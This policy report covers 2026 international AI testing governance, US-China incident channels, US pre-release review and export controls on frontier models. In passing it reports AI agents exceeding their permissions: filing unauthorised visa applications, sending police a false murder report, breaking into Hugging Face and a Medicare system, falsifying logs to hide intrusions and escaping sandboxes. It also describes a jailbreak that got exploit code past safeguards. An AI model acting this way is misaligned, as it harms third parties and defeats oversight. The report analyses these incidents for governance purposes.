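CAISI hosted the meeting, and NIST noted that the consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. So the United States was still shaping the Network's methods five months after it did not take part in the agent exercise.

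### The best-practice document of July 2026

The American draft, NIST AI 800-2, became the main foundation for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which members completed for their Seoul meeting. It covers only tests that use existing question sets and automatic grading. Its most specific advice is to divide the questions into three groups:

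- two to five for a first look at how the model behaves
- 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which nobody looks at until then

The percentages are rules of thumb, but failing to keep the groups separate is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

Evaluators should also record the temperature, whether safeguards were on and which company hosted the model, because hosts may run versions of the same model that differ in quality. They should check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgements and keep full logs. The advice also covers newer problems, such as models that search for the answers online or behave differently when they detect a test.

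The document does not cover jailbreak testing, agents, assessments that need specialist knowledge, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. An evaluator who follows its advice can measure how well a model answers questions about biology, but not how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory. The government institutes' tests of unreleased models cover much of what the document leaves out, particularly safeguards and agents.

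Members have begun to fill some of the gaps. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems, and France's has advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test would inform. The Network plans to emphasize agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI.

### A retreat from safety or a narrower focus

Critics see the new name as part of a general retreat from safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, cites the renaming of the British and American institutes and the change in the titles of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley Park to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It concedes that each change had its own cause, but says they all moved away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*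 (2025) says Britain moved away from AI safety to match American priorities. In May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further and claims that the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that the Network's coordinating role is increasingly nominal. The first claim is too strong, because the Network's mission statement never obliged members to test together, and the United States helped with the hacking tests of February 2025 and tested Kimi K3 with Britain in July 2026.

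Others think the narrower focus has allowed useful cooperation to continue. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts continued American membership among the safety measures that survived the change of administration. It advises Europeans to propose work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy to Washington and to avoid the label "AI safety". Finlay (2026) calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations of the summit series in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. A name about measurement is probably easier to defend in Washington than one about safety, though no member has given this as the reason for the name change.

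The name is weak evidence for either view, because the Network wasn't checking unreleased models for catastrophic risks under its old name either, and its pilot used primary-school maths. The lack of new exercises supports the critics better. Members published three in nine months, and by November 2026 Adan and colleagues still counted only three. But the last of these came out five months before the renaming, so the new name can't have caused the gap. The evidence for a useful narrowing is what the Americans have done since the renaming. They stayed in the Network, hosted its San Diego meeting and supplied the draft that its first guidance builds on.

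## Reporting incidents and risks between governments

Unlike testing, reporting lets a state control what it shares and when, so even rivals can agree to it. But the recipient usually can't check a report, and may never learn about incidents or risks that the other side chose not to report. Break-ins are a partial exception, because the victim's own computers may hold traces of them.

A government's warning about a risk, for example that models have become better at some kind of attack, can wait for the next meeting. News of an incident is urgent, so somebody has to be on duty to receive it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue for risks and a separate channel for incidents.

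### The agreement of September 25, 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents when he met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, which left out one of the most contentious issues.

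Trump and Xi took up the proposal at their Washington summit later that week. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. Xinhua published China's official version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. The table compares the Chinese text with the American one, as quoted by The Korea Times.

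| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
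| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so close that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. This probably makes no practical difference, because Trump uses the new term for AI in general. The dates also differ slightly, so an exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

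Neither passage commits a government to hand over test results. China listed the AI agreement seventh of eight outcomes. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua reported separately from the AI channel.

The morning after the White House released its text, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not explained how companies would pass information to the channel, although companies will often be the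 first to know that something has gone wrong.

### Four requirements for a working channel

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described to VOA what the two governments would have to build. His remarks amount to a chain with four links:

1. a duty on companies in each country to report serious incidents to their own government
2. a threshold, agreed by both governments, for telling the other side
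3. technical staff whose job is to send and receive the alerts
4. protection for the sensitive information in them

The United States has demanded that companies report incidents, but it has not made this a clear legal duty. On October 9, 2026, the SI Force, the task force that coordinates Trump's AI policy, announced that companies must promptly disclose incidents involving their models and fix them quickly. The announcement followed several incidents at Anthropic. One of its models had filed 20 visa applications during testing, using a public form on the State Department's website, and Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. The task force called notification a national security obligation and said it would not tolerate delays, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

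The statement has no legal force of its own. It contains no enforcement mechanism or penalty, and a presidential task force can't create a legal duty without a statute or a rule based on one. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president impose certain controls on industry. In January 2024, its Commerce Department began using the act to require some developers to report safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Trump revoked Biden's AI order a year later.

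On November 12, more than a month after the SI Force's announcement, the task force was still discussing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Not reporting an incident could anger the administration, which deters companies that want government business from staying silent. But a court could not enforce the October statement on its own.

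Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a report would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a government database without doing damage would be reportable under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

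A low threshold for reporting could produce so many notices that the recipient stops taking them seriously, and each one would give a rival some information about the sender's models. A high threshold would leave out minor intrusions, even though the victim may not be able to tell a minor accident from the beginning of an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The governments might therefore need one threshold for contact between technical staff and a much higher one for alerting national leaders.

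The first US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, show why it matters who staffs a channel between governments. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while the United States wanted to manage specific risks from the technology.

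The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the channel's end mainly to how the Americans had staffed it. An incident channel is even more vulnerable to a change of administration, because it may go unused for months and then have to work within hours. Assigning it to a permanent office would be safer than relying on a named official, though CAISI, the obvious candidate on the American side, has had trouble keeping a director.

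A useful alert has to identify which systems an agent entered and, preferably, how it got in. These details could also expose a security flaw that others might exploit, or an ability that the developer had not made public. Triolo says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

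Companies also need to know that a report will not be used against them. At its November meeting, the US task force considered how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some of the monitoring companies do to defend their networks, was due to expire in December.

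### Where an alert would stop today

A real case from Australia shows how such a channel might work, if we imagine that the website involved had belonged to the Chinese health authorities. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

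OpenAI would first have to notice the intrusion. In 2026, AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic told the State Department in October about a visa application that its model had filed in May. The agents may also make discovery harder. Nearly 700 of them took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If Chinese technicians found the intrusion first, Beijing might know only that an American company's system had broken into a government website.

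If OpenAI did notice, it would probably tell Washington, because the administration has publicly said it expects this. American officials would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. If they only followed agreed procedure, the alert would stop there, because the two governments have published no reporting threshold and no contact. Officials could decide, without breaking any commitment in the September texts, that an intrusion into a statistics service was too minor to mention.

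The United States and China could also send warnings through existing contacts, since Bessent knows He Lifeng and both countries have embassies. A dedicated channel would add a recipient who expects the call and knows what it means. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the governments still lack a shared understanding of how to respond, so they could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

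If the incident went in the other direction, with a Chinese company's agent inside an American government system, reporting it would depend on China's domestic reporting rules. The same threshold and contact would also be missing.

### What the Shenzhen talks added

Before Trump and Xi met again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said on November 10 that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing access, but it would have brought China into a discussion that the Network's members have been having without it. The Chinese summary of the September agreement had not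 mentioned testing.

The leaders met on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

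Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. It would extend an understanding from 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't help an official decide whether to report a break-in.

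It is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. As of November 17 the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and neither Global Times' account of the leaders' meeting nor CNA's analysis mentions a round or any progress on the incident channel. In the September texts the governments promised only an "exchange", so officials could perhaps count the leaders' own conversation as one, though it would not bring together the people who would have to run the channel.

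Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing saw infighting in Washington and didn't know whom it could talk to. The US Commerce Department had also tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Export controls had been left off the agenda in September, but they still affected US-China relations in November.

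Specialists disagree about how much more to expect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The Shenzhen meeting may have achieved a little of that. The incident channel needs more than a conversation, because the two governments must agree on a telephone number and a list of events that warrant a call, but they can do that without much trust.

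### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

Companies can also report publicly on AI risks through a standard questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, created a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process, which began during Japan's 2023 presidency. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use the questionnaire to describe how they follow the code. The topics include risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

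All governments, including those outside the G7, can read companies' answers in the OECD's reporting system, and no state has to disclose anything itself. But the answers describe a company's general practices, so they can't replace an alert about a recent intrusion. Participation is voluntary. The OECD encourages annual updates and lists the participants, but it does not endorse or certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

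Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that committed to take part at the launch. Seven are Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and six are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). None are from the other five G7 countries or from China. The list also leaves out two leading American developers, Meta and xAI.

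More organisations, from a wider range of countries, eventually took part in the first round. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists reports from 19 organisations in the first batch. An analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito covered 20, and OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 reports for the round. These are successive counts of the same round, so they don't show growth between rounds.

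In May 2026 the OECD launched a shorter, revised version for a broader group of companies, including small and medium-sized ones. More than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). That is at least twice the number of reports in the first round, but some companies may not fulfil their pledges, and it is unclear from the available figures whether actual reporting has risen or fallen. Companies can now submit at any time, so there is no closing date at which to count a second round.

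Even a clear rise in the number of reports might not mean that more frontier developers are taking part. Fifty small firms that build products on other companies' models could double the total while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers stayed away. For a government worried about the most capable systems, the number of frontier developers that file a report and update it every year would be a much better measure.

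## How the United States came to review models before its allies

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested new models together, and neither had to wait for the other. In 2026 the White House moved to first review, in which a country's own agencies examine a domestic company's model before any foreign government may. The change began with an executive order on cybersecurity in June, and by September Britain had lost early access to at least one new model.

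### The executive order of June 2, 2026

On May 21 President Trump rejected a stricter draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two versions were otherwise substantially the same.

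Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hackers. Section 2 directs federal agencies to strengthen their own networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse in which the government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Going first matters to Washington because a model that is very good at finding flaws helps defenders most while attackers don't yet have it.

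Section 3 deals with new models. Its first clause gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, although CAISI and AISI have tested for both dangers since 2024.

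The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Similarly, allied institutes can't work out for themselves which models the US government will want to see first.

In the second clause, the president told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
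2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
3. choose those partners together with the government

ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) described the review as lasting up to a month before public release. The text places the review earlier, in the 30 days before the partners get the model, and public release may come after that.

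The order does not mention allied governments. AISI might count as a trusted partner and have to wait until the American period was over, or it might have no place in the sequence. The order does not prohibit a developer from giving AISI a model at the same time as the NSA, but a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House would probably ask first.

Under the third clause, Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers keep control over when they release a model and that the government has no veto. This is true of the order but not of the government's powers as a whole, because the clause limits only what Section 3 authorises and Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under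 other laws. The Commerce Department used one such authority, export control, ten days later.

The order also gave CAISI, AISI's usual partner, a smaller role than the NSA. It lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as a body to consult. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

### The June directive and the limits on GPT-5.6

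In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work under the name Project Glasswing. On June 9 the company released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

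At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

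The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a second reported reason, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

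Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its own tests, reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

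The company stood to benefit from these conclusions, though the government could easily have repeated the comparison. The result for Kimi matters most because, if a Chinese model could already do the same work, cutting foreigners off from Fable denied China little.

Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the restriction, as Anthropic described it, covered AISI's foreign staff like any other foreigners. The European Union had received an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

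Officials then turned to OpenAI. News emerged on June 25 that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

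OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and global partners. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company as calling this a short-term step towards wider availability in the coming weeks. OpenAI complied after only a request, without an export directive, but its main competitor's newest models were offline at the time, which gave OpenAI a good reason to agree.

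Anthropic regained access in stages. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress". On June 30 the Commerce Department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others, including foreign partners.

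Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, DW reported. The company had trained a new classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised American agencies expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for testing. It made no similar promise to allied governments in the same announcement.

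### How export law reaches a model on a server

The US Export Administration Regulations have long covered software, source code and unpublished technical data sent electronically, as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This is presumably why the June directive extended to Anthropic's foreign staff.

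In its letter of June 30, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models, including for deemed exports. So the directive had evidently required a government licence for foreign access.

These rules suit a file better than an online service. If Anthropic sent London a copy of a model's trained parameters, something identifiable would cross the border. But when a user in London types a question, the parameters stay on the server and only text comes back. Hoefer asks whether the export in that case is the parameters, the act of answering or the capability itself, and observes that the government is working this out through enforcement instead of public rule-making. In June the department avoided the question by controlling access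 itself. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised that developers may now need to consider how to establish their users' nationality.

In 2024 AISI tested models through a programming interface, without taking a copy. If that kind of access needs a licence, the US government can stop a British test by refusing one, without changing the agreement between AISI and the company.

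How often this could happen depends on what makes a model dangerous enough to control. Hoefer describes two approaches. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do substantially more than existing tools do, which was essentially Anthropic's argument about Fable. Or they could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whether or not other tools already offer it. The second approach would cover nearly every frontier model, but a serious argument for it is that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every rival model can do.

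The directive of June 12 looks like the broader approach, but the removal doesn't, because Anthropic had improved the safeguards without changing what the underlying model could do. When Hoefer wrote, the government had no published standard linking test findings to restrictions, so an ally could not tell which result would cause it to lose access.

### How Britain lost and regained access

News reports disagree about which Mythos models AISI had tested before September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute received Mythos 5 when it launched in April, but the model launched that month was Mythos Preview. AISI tested Mythos Preview, and Computing reported the institute's findings in *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

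Anthropic confirmed that AISI worked on the safeguards for one of the June models, Fable 5, before its launch. AISI also had access to another, Mythos 5, at some point, since 43 of the 122 hacking test runs it reviewed after a security incident involved that model. Later in the year AISI ran hacking tests on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card for the model, so the June controls interrupted British testing but did not end it.

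| Model | When | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | AISI published findings |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Tested Fable's safeguards before release; had Mythos 5 at some point |
| Claude Opus 5 | Between June and September | Ran hacking tests reported in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late summer | Tested before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No access before release |
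| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | White House reportedly asked the companies to hold back |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Under test by October 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Tested before release |

Anthropic left Britain's AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly.

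AISI still had some access to new models. It had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards. AISI could presumably examine Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards would block many of the hacking and biology tasks that it most wants to measure. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not have Mythos 5.1, as The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted.

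On September 7 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete, AISI's director, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. His letter did not mention Mythos. De Zoete addressed AISI's lack of access to the model in a letter to Byrne the same month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access". By his account, Anthropic had excluded every organisation outside the US, not just AISI, and nearly two years of joint work had not earned Britain, a close ally, an exception.

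Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. The official also cited the fact that "they're American companies" and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint. If so, the policy must have allowed AISI to test models after American agencies but before release, because AISI had done so with GPT-6 Astra weeks earlier. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

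On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The change followed lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That was weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, not to Google.

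Better evidence came with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and called its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Britain's AISI had tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Britain had missed Mythos 5.1 about ten weeks earlier.

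### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries with AI's help while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

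American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). On December 2 the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

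The order of events resembled first review in that American agencies were ahead of Britain, a close ally. But Britain received information rather than a model to test, and it depended on Washington's willingness to share. A country with weaker ties to American security agencies might have had to wait for the public statement.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary new model. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and anyone who learns of a weakness before then could leak it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, saying that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside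 one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, keeping such findings from allies may leave them unprepared without keeping the findings from adversaries for long.

### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The June order creates no licensing system, but Congress could create one by statute. As of December 4, 2026, its members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

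Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

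A statute could make the American review permanent, and it would meet part of Anthropic's complaint about June, because the company called in *Redeploying Fable 5* for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The effect on allies is harder to predict. An American right to test models would not by itself give AISI the same right, and a regulator in the middle of a formal approval might not want a foreign institute examining the same model. But with published rules, the British could at least know when they would get access, which they could not know in September.

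### A precaution of weeks or a lasting claim to go first

The restrictions were short. The export controls lasted 18 days, the order limits the government's early access to 30 days, and the reported reversal on British testing came less than three weeks after the September 22 launches. The official reason is also consistent with a temporary precaution, since the United States no longer needs a head start once American systems are patched.

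AISI's own record gives Washington some reason to be cautious about who handles these models. AISI found 19 cases of unauthorised action by agents in 10 of the 122 hacking runs it reviewed. However, the reported reasons for the White House's request do not include these cases, and American companies' own tests had also led to break-ins.

One weakness of keeping Britain out as a security measure is that British defenders need the same warning as American ones, because British hospitals and banks use much of the same software. Chatham House argues that restricting allies and foreign safety institutes does not prepare the United States for a global crisis involving AI, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in one.

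Other evidence suggests that the American claim to review models first will last. The reason "because they're American companies" will apply equally to every future model. The June order has no expiry date, and Anthropic's promise of early access for American agencies outlasted the controls. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies' lists of trusted partners would need explicit government approval. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. Both accounts can be true if companies regard refusal as too risky. Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected practice.

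The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a less convincing explanation. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and the two were in court. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6 and included OpenAI in the September request, so the quarrel cannot be the whole explanation.

The United States probably intends to keep reviewing models before its allies, though how long they wait is open to negotiation. Britain's return in October and November fits this reading, because AISI can test a model before release even if American agencies have already seen it. In the October reversal, officials withdrew a request rather than a published rule, so they could make the same request again. A member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, has predicted that restrictions on access to American models "will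 happen again", according to the debate record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Even a short wait could leave AISI too little time to test a model before release. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests and manual follow-up can take up to four weeks in all. If American agencies used their full 30 days and the company then launched the model publicly straight away, AISI would have no time to test it first unless the company postponed the launch or included AISI among the trusted partners that get the model before the public does.

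## China's own testing system and its place outside the Network

Developers of most leading Chinese models usually publish the trained parameters, so AISI and CAISI can test these models without anyone's permission or a queue like Washington's for American models, but only after release. Before release, Chinese companies answer to their own government, whose binding rules mainly cover services for the public and do not require tests for dangerous abilities. China is not a member of the Network and has founded its own international organisation.

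### Registration and security assessment

The main binding text is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The company may have to complete a security assessment and file its service with the authorities before launch. It also has duties covering training data and the people who label it, and officials may inspect the data and the algorithms. Other duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, continue after launch.

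These duties apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a company that trained a very capable model and used it only internally would apparently have none of them. The rules also do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training, an arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for the United States.

Chinese officials can hold products back, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. In 2023 companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, finished writing the rules, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

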